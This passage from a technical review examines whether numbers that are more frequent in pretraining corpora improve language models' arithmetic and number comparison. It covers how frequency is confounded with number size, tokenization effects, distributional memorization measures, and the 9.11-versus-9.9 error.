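Psychologists have had the same difficulty in studying human arithmetic. People generally take longer and make more mistakes as the numbers in a problem grow, a pattern called the problem-size effect. One proposed cause is practice, since people may retrieve an answer faster if they have seen the problem more often. Other proposed causes are the slower strategies people use when retrieval fails and the time they spend checking for errors. *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (Pati, Rogers and Zhu, 2017) reviews this work and cites a count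 of addition problems in early school textbooks, in which the operands 2, 3 and 4 were significantly more frequent than 5 to 9.

They then simulated a learner who recites multiplication tables but often stops early. Each of 10,000 trials picked a random table and a random stopping point. The learner therefore reached 2 × 2 in eight out of ten recitations of the 2 times table, but reached 9 × 9 in only one out of ten recitations of the 9 times table. Response time in the simulation was inversely proportional to how often a pair had come up. Larger problems took longer, as they do for people, although the simulation made no problem harder than any other.

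The simulation shows that practice could produce the effect, but not that it does. Pati and colleagues assumed the rule linking practice to speed, and they acknowledge significant differences between their simulated times and the human ones. Performance in the simulation depends only on frequency, whereas in the invented example above it depended only on size. In both cases performance gets worse as the numbers get larger and rarer, so we can't tell from such a slope whether size or frequency is responsible.

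### How to separate frequency from size

One way to separate them is to compare pairs of numbers that differ in frequency but in little else. In the invented example, suppose 24 became more common than 23, which is plausible because 24 has many divisors. Accuracy would still be 76% for 24 and 77% for 23, so the comparison would correctly show no benefit from frequency, even though the gap between the top and bottom tenths would still be 90 points.

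Pairs of numbers that differ in frequency but are similar in size and divisibility are scarce below 100, because frequency there follows both so closely. Years are a better source because people mention recent years more than other numbers of that size, as Woodin and colleagues note. For example, 2017 and 2027 are both prime, both end in 7, and differ in size by half a percent, but text written before 2021 must contain 2017 far more often. Working out 2017 × 3 = 6051 takes the same steps as 2027 × 3 = 6081. If a model trained on such text did better with the more common year across many pairs and multipliers, neither size nor divisors could explain it. Tokenization still could if 2017 were a single token and 2027 were not, so the test would suit models that tokenize each digit separately.

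The other way is a regression, which uses all the numbers at once:

Acc(x) = a + b · log ω(x) + c · log x + d₂D₂(x) + d₃D₃(x) + d₅D₅(x) + d₁₀D₁₀(x) + error

Here ω(x) is the frequency of x, and D₂(x) is 1 if x is divisible by 2 and 0 otherwise. D₃, D₅ and D₁₀ are defined in the same way. The coefficient b estimates how much accuracy changes with frequency among numbers of the same size and divisibility. If frequency predicts accuracy only because it correlates with those properties, b should be close to zero.

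The estimate would be imprecise with only 100 operands. If size explains 82% of the variance in log frequency in the Pile, as it does in English books, the standard error of b is about 2.4 times what it would be if frequency and size were unrelated, and the divisibility terms increase it further. The regression must also model the effect of size correctly. In the invented example, accuracy falls linearly with x, not log x, so the equation above could wrongly attribute some of the effect of size to frequency. Using larger operands and comparing several forms of the size term would help with both problems.

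No study appears to have done either of these things for arithmetic accuracy using counts from the model's own corpus. Razeghi and colleagues didn't control for size or divisibility. The Pythia team's counts at successive stages of training don't separate frequency from size, because small numbers were presumably the most common at every stage. Experiments that set the frequency of operands during training avoid this problem, because the researcher can make large or prime numbers common.

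### What later studies controlled for

Taware (2023), in *Study of Pretraining Bias and Frequencies*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, varied the numbers in the prompt's solved examples and found that frequent numbers led to better performance. This is an intervention, since the experimenter chooses the examples. But unless the experimenter matches the numbers for size, the frequent ones will usually also be smaller, and simpler examples might make the task clearer for reasons unrelated to the corpus.

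*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a test built from school word problems, controls for number size by adding the logarithms of all the numbers in a question, so 24 and 18 contribute log 24 + log 18. The paper suggests that large numbers might cause errors because they take more tokens and because they are rarer in training data. The measure is a sensible control for studying other effects, such as that of changing a problem, but it does not separate the effect of size from that of frequency, which the present question requires.

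*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) examined how far apart models place different numbers in their internal representations. The logarithm of a number's size explained 55–63% of the variation that other predictors left over, compared with 8–15% for its number of digits. Nouns matched with the numbers for frequency showed no comparable ordering, which suggests that the ordering of numbers isn't just a by-product of how common they are. Models seem to represent size itself, which could plausibly influence their arithmetic, but the analysis doesn't measure whether their answers are correct.

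Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, compared corpora instead of numbers. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented pretraining corpora, measured how steeply frequency falls with size in each, and examined nine models trained on those corpora. Models trained on corpora where frequency fell less steeply compressed large numbers less in their internal representations. This design avoids the confounding with size because the numbers are the same for every model. With only four corpora, though, other differences between them could easily explain the result, and the researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

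*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no clear advantage for frequent numbers in text embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for uses such as search. It inferred each number's frequency from the length of its vector in the model. The group classed as frequent included very small numbers but also large ones such as 1800 and 2000. This mix makes frequency less confounded with size, which makes the lack of a clear advantage interesting. But vector length is an indirect sign of frequency, and these models don't write out answers to sums.

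A model might calculate well but misread less common numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the vectors for number tokens follow a wave-like pattern in many models, and that departures from the pattern account for some arithmetic errors. Adjusting the imprecise vectors to fit the pattern improved accuracy. Misreading numbers is therefore a real source of error, but it could explain the frequency effect only if rarer numbers have less precise vectors.

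### Tokenization

Frequency can also affect accuracy through the tokenizer, even when the model doesn't recall any answers. GPT-J's tokenizer, like GPT-3's, merges frequent strings, so a common number is more likely to have its own token. Singh and Strouse found that nearly all three-digit multiples of 10 have their own token in GPT-3's vocabulary, but only some other three-digit numbers do. The model can therefore write the answer as a single token more often when the operands are round.

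Their main experiment, on OpenAI's 2023 models, shows how much tokenization can matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the operands become (830, 208, 0) and (352, 945, 6), and the answer becomes (118, 315, 36). The tokens don't line up, because the 8 in 830 stands for millions and the first 1 in 118 for tens of millions. Writing the numbers with commas forces the groups to start from the right, which gives (8, 302, 080), (3, 529, 456) and (11, 831, 536). Each group in the answer then depends on the groups of the operands in the same position, plus a possible carry.

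Singh and Strouse compared left-to-right and right-to-left tokens on 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right with left-to-right tokens and 97.8% with right-to-left tokens, while GPT-4 got 84.4% and 98.9%. Most of the difference came from sums whose answer has more digits than either operand. On a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of such sums right with left-to-right tokens.

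Singh and Strouse also replaced the comma with other separators, and GPT-3.5 did about as well with numbers like 8#302#080. Hardly anyone writes numbers that way, so the comma's familiarity from the training data wasn't the main reason for the result. Separators that kept the left-to-right groups didn't help, so the extra tokens don't explain the result either. When the prompt led the model to repeat the problem with right-to-left groups before answering, the model recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes a tokenizer that groups digits from the right by itself, so the text doesn't need separators.

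Newer models still misalign digits. In *AI-rithmetic*, shifted operands and wrong borderline carries together made up 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shifts often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, possibly because tokens can contain several digits.

### A test for frequency in GPT-3.5's errors

Singh and Strouse also looked for the frequency effect directly. They had no access to GPT-3.5's corpus, so they estimated how frequent each token was from the order in which the tokenizer had created them. The tokenizer merges common strings first, so an early token is probably a frequent one. For each wrong token in an answer, they checked whether it was more frequent by this measure than the right one. If frequency made no difference, the wrong token should be the more frequent one about half the time.

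With left-to-right tokens, the wrong token was more frequent than the correct one in 238 of 425 errors (56%), which is statistically significant (p = 0.005) but only about 25 more than expected by chance. With right-to-left tokens, it was more frequent in 15 of 25 errors, which could easily be chance. When GPT-3.5 got the fourth digit wrong in a long answer, it chose the most frequent of the ten candidate tokens about 16% of the time, against 10% by chance. When an answer was off by one, it chose the most frequent of the three nearest candidates in 7 of 24 cases with right-to-left tokens and 17 of 53 with left-to-right tokens, both close to the one third expected by chance. Singh and Strouse conclude that their experiments show "mild to no evidence" of frequency effects.

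This doesn't contradict the 2022 result. Singh and Strouse call their measure imperfect. It ranks tokens by frequency but doesn't count them, and it applies to tokens, such as the 118 at the start of 11831536, rather than to whole numbers. It also comes from the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. More importantly, Singh and Strouse asked whether wrong answers tend towards frequent tokens, whereas Razeghi and colleagues asked whether problems with frequent operands are easier. Operands of seven to nine digits are nearly all rare, so the experiment had little chance of finding an effect like the one found in GPT-J.

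### Ceilings and floors

Even with a perfect control for size, overall accuracy would limit how large the performance gap could be. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems with 99% accuracy, so it makes ten errors, and each tenth contains 100 problems. The gap is widest if all ten errors fall in the least frequent tenth. Accuracy is then 90% there and 100% in the most frequent tenth, a gap of 10 points. In general, if overall accuracy is A per cent, errors can lower accuracy in the least frequent tenth by at most 10 × (100 − A) points.

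The same reasoning applies when a model fails almost everything. At 1% accuracy it has ten right answers, and if all of them fall in the most frequent tenth, the gap is again 10 points. Together, the limits are:

Δ ≤ 10 × A when A is below 10%

Δ ≤ 10 × (100 − A) when A is above 90%

When overall accuracy is between 10% and 90%, any gap up to 100 points is possible. The 2022 study includes cases where accuracy is near zero. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered one of 100 days-to-hours questions correctly (1.0%). In the published version, the gap is 10.0 points by one definition of frequency and zero by the other two, depending only on whether that question falls in the top tenth by frequency.

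Gaps from models of different strength are therefore not comparable, and the difficulty begins before a model reaches either limit. In the following invented example, each model's odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong one) are nine times as high for common numbers as for rare ones:

| Model | Accuracy on common numbers (%) | Accuracy on rare numbers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
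| Weak | 8.3 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Middling | 75.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Strong | 99.0 | 91.7 | 7.3 |

In terms of odds, all three models depend on frequency equally, but the gap grows and then shrinks as they improve. This may partly explain why the gap grew with model size among the Pythia models, the smallest of which multiplied badly at any frequency. For the same reason, a small gap is weak evidence about whether frequency still affects a 2026 model that scores nearly perfectly on two-digit multiplication. Reporting odds ratios would make comparisons fairer, though the ratios become unstable when models make only a few errors. Another option is to give stronger models harder problems, so that all the models score in the middle of the range.

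The limits also help interpret GPT-J's results on converting decades to years, the one task on which its gap vanished. With eight examples in the prompt, accuracy was 99.6%, so the gap couldn't have exceeded about 4 points, and a gap of zero means little. With four examples, accuracy was 96.7% and the gap could have reached about 33 points, but Razeghi and colleagues measured only 2.9. The ceiling doesn't explain so small a gap, but number size might, because putting a 0 on the end of 87 is hardly any harder than putting one on the end of 8.

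## Corpus statistics for word problems and for facts

Counting single numbers suits a question like "What is 23 times 18?", which contains little besides its operands. It is less informative about word problems, where a model also has to read several sentences to work out what to calculate. It also can't show whether arithmetic depends on the corpus in the same way as factual knowledge, which a model can only get from text. Later researchers therefore counted phrases and pairs of terms, and applied the same measure to quiz questions, translation and mathematics.

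The main study of this kind is *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, which Wang, Antoniades and colleagues first posted in July 2024 and last revised in March 2025. It introduced distributional memorization, which requires estimating probabilities from corpus counts. This is hard because a test question and its answer rarely appear in the corpus word for word.

### Pairs of related phrases

Wang and colleagues get around this by breaking each question and its correct answer into short phrases of n words, called n-grams. An embedding model turns each phrase into a vector, and the researchers pair a phrase from the question with one from the answer if their vectors point in similar enough directions. They then drop pairs whose phrases never occur together in the corpus. For a German sentence and its English translation, one of the remaining pairs is "Morgen" and "Tomorrow". For a quiz question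 about who sang "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face", the pairs include "ever saw face" and "Roberta Flack".

For each pair, they count how often the question phrase x occurs in the corpus, C(x), and how often both phrases occur in the same document, C(x, y). Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of how likely y is to appear, given x:

P_corpus(y | x) = C(x, y) / C(x)

The corresponding figure for the model, P_model(y | x), is the probability it assigns to y after reading the question and the correct answer up to that point. If y consists of several tokens, their probabilities are multiplied. Distributional memorization is the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the two, taken over all pairs in the test set:

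Mem = ρ(log P_corpus, log P_model)

The logarithms make no difference to the result, since they don't change the order of the values. An example with four pairs and invented figures shows the calculation:

| Question phrase and answer | C(x) | C(x, y) | P_corpus | Rank | P_model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital of France", Paris | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| "large fleshy root", tapioca | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |
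| "abolish capital punishment", Norway | 4,000 | 80 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
| "ever saw face", Roberta Flack | 50,000 | 500 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.05 | 3 |

The ranks differ by 0, 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences sum to 6. Spearman's formula then gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/(4 × 15) = 0.4. A value of 1 would mean that the model's ranking of the answers is identical to their ranking by corpus count, and a value near 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

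This calculation uses only the probability of the correct answer, not the model's own answer. The correlation can therefore be high or low whether the model gets every question right or every question wrong.

### Searching the corpus

Counts like these require a search engine for the corpus, and Wang and colleagues used two. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, WIMBD, which covers ten corpora including the Pile. It uses an inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word, so it can find documents with two given words by comparing two lists. The second is *Infini-gram* (2024), which can look up phrases of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens.

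Infini-gram is less suited to counting pairs. It finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, and it estimates the count when either term occurs more than 500,000 times, according to *Counting Clues* (2025), which used it to count diagnoses and symptoms. Wang and colleagues found that these estimates sometimes miss rare pairs, so they counted pairs with WIMBD and single phrases with infini-gram. Two-digit operands occur millions of times in the Pile, so infini-gram's pair counts for them would all be estimates.

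Counting by document creates a different problem for numbers. A document that mentions both "fleshy root" and "tapioca" is probably about cassava, but a long document may contain every number below 100 without including any multiplication. Elazar and colleagues report that the longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens. The five-word window that Razeghi and colleagues used for operands is much stricter and probably better suited to arithmetic.

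### The longest matching context

Wang and colleagues compared their phrase pairs with infini-gram's ∞-gram model, which also estimates probabilities from the corpus. To predict a token, the model searches the corpus for an exact match to all the text before that token. If there is no match, the model drops the first token of the text and searches again, until it finds one. The estimated probability is the share of matches followed by the token being predicted.

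Suppose the text is "The color of the sky is the same as the" and the next word is "ocean". If the longest ending of this text that occurs in the corpus is "is the same as the", and "ocean" follows 8 of its 40,000 occurrences, the estimated probability of "ocean" is 0.0002. The word "sky" doesn't affect the estimate, even though it makes "ocean" a sensible continuation.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports that about 89% of the ∞-gram model's matches for TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, were at most five tokens long. In a word problem, the numbers often appear several sentences before the answer, so matches this short would usually exclude them. Phrase pairs can link distant parts of a text, and they predicted the language models' probabilities at least as well as the ∞-gram model did on both TriviaQA and MMLU, a set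 of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

### Results for four kinds of task

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to the Pythia models, using TriviaQA, MMLU, translations between English and six other European languages, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. They also tested two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on GSM8K.

| Task | Distributional memorization | Change in larger models |
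|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 with three-word phrases | Rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need knowledge | Above 0.25 with three-word phrases | Falls |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need reasoning | Lower than for knowledge with three-word phrases, similar with five-word phrases | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | Larger models produce more phrase pairs that never occur in the corpus |
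| GSM8K | Not significant for Pythia or OLMo | The two rankings disagree more |

Larger models did better on all of these tasks, but the correlation grew with model size only on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization for facts and more on generalization for reasoning. The contrast between TriviaQA and the other tasks supports the claim about facts, but even on TriviaQA, a correlation of about 0.35 leaves most of the variation in the model's ranking unexplained.

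The second half is harder to accept, because Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization. A model that assigned probabilities at random would have a correlation near zero and so count as generalizing almost perfectly. The correlation could also be low because the phrase pairs are badly chosen, and the researchers acknowledge that the quality of the pairs depends heavily on the filter. A low correlation shows that these counts predict the model's probabilities poorly, but it doesn't show what the model does instead.

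The division of MMLU into knowledge and reasoning is also rough. The reasoning group includes elementary mathematics and abstract algebra, but also professional law and college medicine, which presumably depend heavily on recalling facts. So the MMLU results are weak evidence about arithmetic specifically.

### Why the GSM8K result is weak

GSM8K is the only one of the four that consists entirely of mathematical problems, but the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of them. This was too few to plot accuracy against phrase counts, so Wang and colleagues instead compared the models' written steps with the reference solutions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing the vectors of their words. A solution ending in "23 × 18 = 424 pencils" would probably score almost as well as one ending in 414, because nearly all the words are the same.

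The correlation doesn't use BERTScore, but it has a related problem. The model reads the correct solution up to each phrase and only has to predict what comes next, so the result measures how well it predicts the wording of solutions it could rarely have produced itself. The OLMo results have the same weakness, since OLMo-7B solved only about 3% of the problems. It makes little sense to ask whether a skill comes from memorization when the model barely has the skill.

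The researchers added GSM8K during peer review and, for lack of time, took its phrase pairs from the test questions, as they had for MMLU. They took the TriviaQA pairs from a separate training set. This slight difference in procedure is another reason not to read much into small differences between the tasks' values.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions that precede each question, using phrases that were either more common or less common in the corpus. On TriviaQA, OLMo-7B scored 36.4% with common phrasing and 29.8% with rare phrasing. On GSM8K, it scored slightly lower with common phrasing (2.5%) than with rare phrasing (3.1%), a difference of roughly six correct answers on a test set of about a thousand problems. The rewritten instructions also differ in content, not only in frequency. The effect on TriviaQA is more convincing, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about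 mathematics.

### The same measure during training

If the correlation measures how much a model relies on memorized facts, it should rise with the model's ability to recall them. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* tested Pythia models at successive stages of training, using TriviaQA and the ∞-gram version of the measure. The correlation rose, peaked, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA jumped at about the time the correlation stopped rising, so most of the improvement came afterwards.

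The researchers suggest that the models first learn which words tend to follow short phrases and only later learn to use longer contexts, though they describe their findings as mainly correlational. A model can't deduce who sang a particular song, so the later gains on TriviaQA must largely reflect facts from the training data. If recall can improve that much while the correlation stays flat, a low ∞-gram correlation on arithmetic isn't good evidence that a model hasn't memorized the answers.

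### Pairs of terms in factual recall

In their study of linear maps for facts, Merullo and colleagues compared counts of pairs with counts of single terms. They rate a linear map by what they call causality, the share of edits made with the map that change the model's prediction as intended. For example, they use the map to change the model's internal vector for Miles Davis and check whether the model now predicts that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

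Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occur together, such as "France" and "Paris" (0.82), than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurs. The number of co-occurrences needed for a consistently good map was about the same early and late in training, which makes it less likely that the correlation merely reflects the model's general improvement over time. That number was higher for the smaller OLMo model, at about 4,000.

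But a model can answer correctly without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although causality for that relation was only 44% and the star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average. How the model recalls these facts is still an open question.

Studies of other kinds of knowledge also find that co-occurrence matters. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested whether models could expand medical abbreviations and other clinical jargon. Accuracy correlated at 0.56 to 0.72 with the estimated number of times a term appeared with its meaning in the training corpus. Larger models did better on rare terms.

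If models recalled products as they recall capitals, how often an operand and answer appear together should predict accuracy better than how often the operand appears alone. Razeghi and colleagues found the widest performance gap for operand and answer together, but number size can produce a similar pattern. Merullo and colleagues didn't include arithmetic in this study, although Merullo later examined it with a partly different team, using the curvature of a model's loss. Multiplication also differs from the relations they studied because the product of 23 depends on the multiplier. One could treat "times 18" as a relation that links 23 to 414 and 24 to 432, and test whether a linear map works better for multipliers whose products are common in the corpus.

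### Numbers and the text around them

In at least one case, numbers behave somewhat like subjects in facts. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or "is". They defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which present or future verbs were more likely than past ones. OLMo 2 is pretrained in two stages on different data. From the first stage to the second, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in the data gives 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

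The models' predictions therefore depend on how numbers and words occur together in the corpus, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that the internal mechanism resembles factual recall. But choosing a verb's tense is much simpler than computing a product, because the model only needs to place a year before or after some point and doesn't have to combine two numbers.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to arithmetic, and they changed the training data instead of only counting what was in it. They trained models with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text, then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from the vector for its token, scoring the classifier from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The models' tokenizer had one token for each number from 0 to 999, so the digits weren't visible in the input.

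The score was 85.4 with the original text. When the researchers moved sequences of numbers from one text to another, so that the numbers no longer matched the words around them, the score fell to 28.8. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that common numbers stayed common, the score fell to chance. When they allowed only one number in each training sequence, the score was 45.0, which suggests that models learn about numbers partly from the words near them and partly from other numbers.

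Each number's frequency stayed about the same, so frequency can't explain these differences. A model evidently needs numbers to appear in informative contexts, not just often. A model trained on the original text also learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers markedly faster than one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But Fu and colleagues didn't make any particular number more or less common, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model represents 24 better than 23 because 24 is more frequent.

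### Whether a low correlation rules out an effect of operand frequency

The lack of a significant link between model probabilities and corpus counts on GSM8K does not necessarily contradict the 2022 study, because the formula for P_corpus largely removes the kind of frequency that Razeghi and colleagues measured. Suppose the phrase "23 boxes" occurs 1,000 times and appears with some phrase from the answer in 10 of those cases, while "24 boxes" occurs 10,000 times and appears with its answer phrase in 100. P_corpus is 0.01 for both. If the model handled 24 much better because that number appeared ten times as often in its training data, P_corpus would still be the same for both problems, so the correlation could not reflect the advantage.

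The choice of phrases makes the measure even less sensitive to operands. The filter keeps phrases with similar meanings, such as "boxes of pencils" and "pencils in total", and there is no particular reason for it to link 23 and 18 to their product, 414. Most of the words in a worked solution aren't numbers. A model's predictions of these words could be unrelated to the corpus counts even if its calculations depended on how common the operands were.

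The two kinds of evidence differed for translation. Translation quality rose strongly with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the corpus, but the correlation between probabilities was not significant. Wang and colleagues interpret this as models learning a general skill from more examples. Similarly, a model could be better at arithmetic with frequent operands because it has seen more examples of them, not because it repeats particular sums.

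In fact, when they plotted performance on GSM8K against raw phrase counts, which don't involve this division, performance tended to rise with the counts, most clearly for the model with 2.8 billion weights. This is only weak support for a frequency effect, because they measured performance with BERTScore, and because they summed the counts for all the pairs in a problem, so longer problems would tend to have higher totals.

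The GSM8K result therefore leaves open whether operand frequency matters. To find out, researchers would need a model that solves perhaps half of the problems and has a public training corpus. They could compare its accuracy on problems with common and less common operands, controlling for the size of the numbers and the number of steps. Unlike counting phrases in the original problems, testing the same problems with different numbers would also keep the wording constant.

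## Judging which number is larger

In July 2024, many leading models gave wrong answers when asked which of two numbers was larger. The task takes no calculation, so one would expect a model that can multiply to find it easy. Chen, in *Maths test stumps AI models*, traces the episode to a Chinese television singing contest. One singer beat another with 13.8% of the online vote to 13.11%, and some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number. People then tried similar pairs on chatbots. Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, reports that 8 of 12 popular models, including GPT-4o, answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

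Training data could explain this mistake in several ways, but researchers have counted much less for comparisons than for arithmetic.

### 9.11 against 9.9

The most common explanation is tokenization. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* notes that many tokenizers split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. The first two tokens match, and 11 is larger than 9. With one token per digit, the first difference would be between 1 and 9, and comparing those digits gives the right answer.

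Multi-digit tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a model with single-digit tokens has made the same mistake in one published answer. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B among the models with single-digit tokens, and *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer from the instruction-tuned version of that model that gives 9.11 as larger than 9.8. The written steps in the answer compare the whole parts, which are equal, and then rank .11 above .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

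Multi-digit tokens don't always produce the mistake either. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, gave Llama 3.1 8B five pairs in which the smaller number looks larger if one reads the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. In a question-and-answer format, the model was wrong about 9.8 and 9.11 and about 10.9 and 10.11, but right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. A model that only compared the last tokens would have got all five wrong. The model also got 9.8 and 9.11 right when the prompt left out the letters Q and A. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but the model always chose the most probable token, so the repetitions add little to a single run.

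The other main explanation is that 9.11 follows 9.9 in much of what people write, including software versions, section numbers, Bible verses and dates written with a point. A model trained on more text of this kind than decimals might apply the wrong order. This would also be an effect of the corpus, but unlike the effect in the 2022 study, it would depend on how often such numbers appear in each kind of context, not on how often 9.11 appears overall. A simpler possibility is that the September 11 attacks made "9.11" a very common string and models tend to choose the more common option. No published study appears to have counted either kind of use in a training corpus.

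Some indirect evidence suggests that models misread the question. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi corrected themselves after users added "in terms of numerical value". This is consistent with the models having first read the numbers as versions or dates. However, they may have switched answers because the follow-up message implied that the first was wrong, and with only two options, switching from the wrong answer always gives the right one.

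The research lab Transluce provided stronger evidence in October 2024 by examining units inside Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the units active during the comparison also responded to Bible verses or to the September 11 attacks, and the model answered correctly when the researchers switched such units off. These units therefore contributed to the mistake, but finding out whether the model would have answered correctly with fewer Bible verses in its corpus would require training another model.

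Asking current models the same question would provide little evidence, because the example became so well known that the answer is probably in the training data of any model trained since 2024. Longer decimals are a better test. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* tested three newer model families on them, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept its accuracy above 90% for much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. The survey attributes such differences to tokenizers, but the models differ in many other ways.

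### Errors by digit position

Whole numbers avoid the confusion with versions and dates. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. Each number is a single token in that model.

| Digit that differs | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
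|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,232 | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 8% |

The model made slightly more errors on the hundreds digit than on the units digit. If it placed each number at a slightly blurred point on a line, it should confuse 121 with 123, which is 2 away, far more often than with 921, which is 800 away. Levy and Geva conclude that the model represents a number digit by digit, even though its tokens don't separate the digits.

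The researchers also trained probes, which are simple functions fitted to read some property from a model's internal vectors. Probes for the separate digits recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time, but a probe for the whole value recovered it less than 1% of the time. The model may still represent roughly how large a number is, since a probe can find the approximate size even when it fails to find the exact value.

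If models handle numbers digit by digit, the frequency of the whole number may matter less than the 2022 study suggests, because every number is built from the same ten digits. Levy and Geva didn't test this. They argue that frequency explains older models' errors more plausibly than newer models', because Llama 3 8B correctly adds seven two-digit numbers about half the time, and there are about 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than any corpus could contain. This is a good argument that the model isn't recalling answers, but it is weak evidence about the effect of operand frequency, because all the operands come from the same hundred common numbers.

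### The same size in different notations

A model can compare 570 with 580 by looking at the digits, but this doesn't work for 5.7 × 10² and 580. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave models pairs with one number in scientific notation and the other in ordinary form, along with one solved example in the prompt. For seven open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the researchers also trained a probe to read from the internal vectors which number was larger, and later fine-tuned the models on the task.

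| Model | Stated answer (%) | Probe (%) | Stated answer after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |

GPT-4.1 scored 94.2% and GPT-4.1 mini 92.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, but their internal vectors aren't public, so no one outside OpenAI can probe them. Yuchi and colleagues report that models compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. That is better than Llama 3 8B did on Levy and Geva's pairs, possibly because the prompts and pairs were different.

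Another set of probes estimated the size of each number. For Mistral 7B, the typical error was about 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B had information about the sizes but didn't use it in their answers, and nearly always gave the second number in the question, whatever the values.

The table makes the gap between the information in the models and the answers they give look larger than it is, because each probe learned from many labelled examples while the model was given only one. Fine-tuning the models on similar examples raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, against about 96% for the probes. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise because the models hadn't learned to turn this information into an answer. Adding the probe's training objective to the fine-tuning raised the average further, to 95%, although Llama 3.1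 did slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

This matters for any study that relates frequency to accuracy, including the one by Razeghi and colleagues, because accuracy can't show whether a model failed to represent the numbers, work out the answer or produce it. Mistral 7B would have a performance gap of about zero on this task even if it represented rare numbers much less precisely, because always choosing the second number is right half the time for common and rare numbers alike. Another model might represent all numbers equally well but produce common ones more often, which would create a gap unrelated to numerical ability. GPT-J had a similar difficulty producing answers, since it failed nearly every addition until the prompt included solved examples. Measuring probe accuracy separately for common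 and rare numbers would help locate any effect of frequency.

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured how much a model's internal vector for a number varies. Across 26 numbers, the vectors of more frequent numbers varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85. The paper attributes this to common numbers appearing in a wider range of contexts. The result counts against the idea that models do better with common numbers because they represent them more consistently. However, the most frequent numbers were also mostly the smallest.

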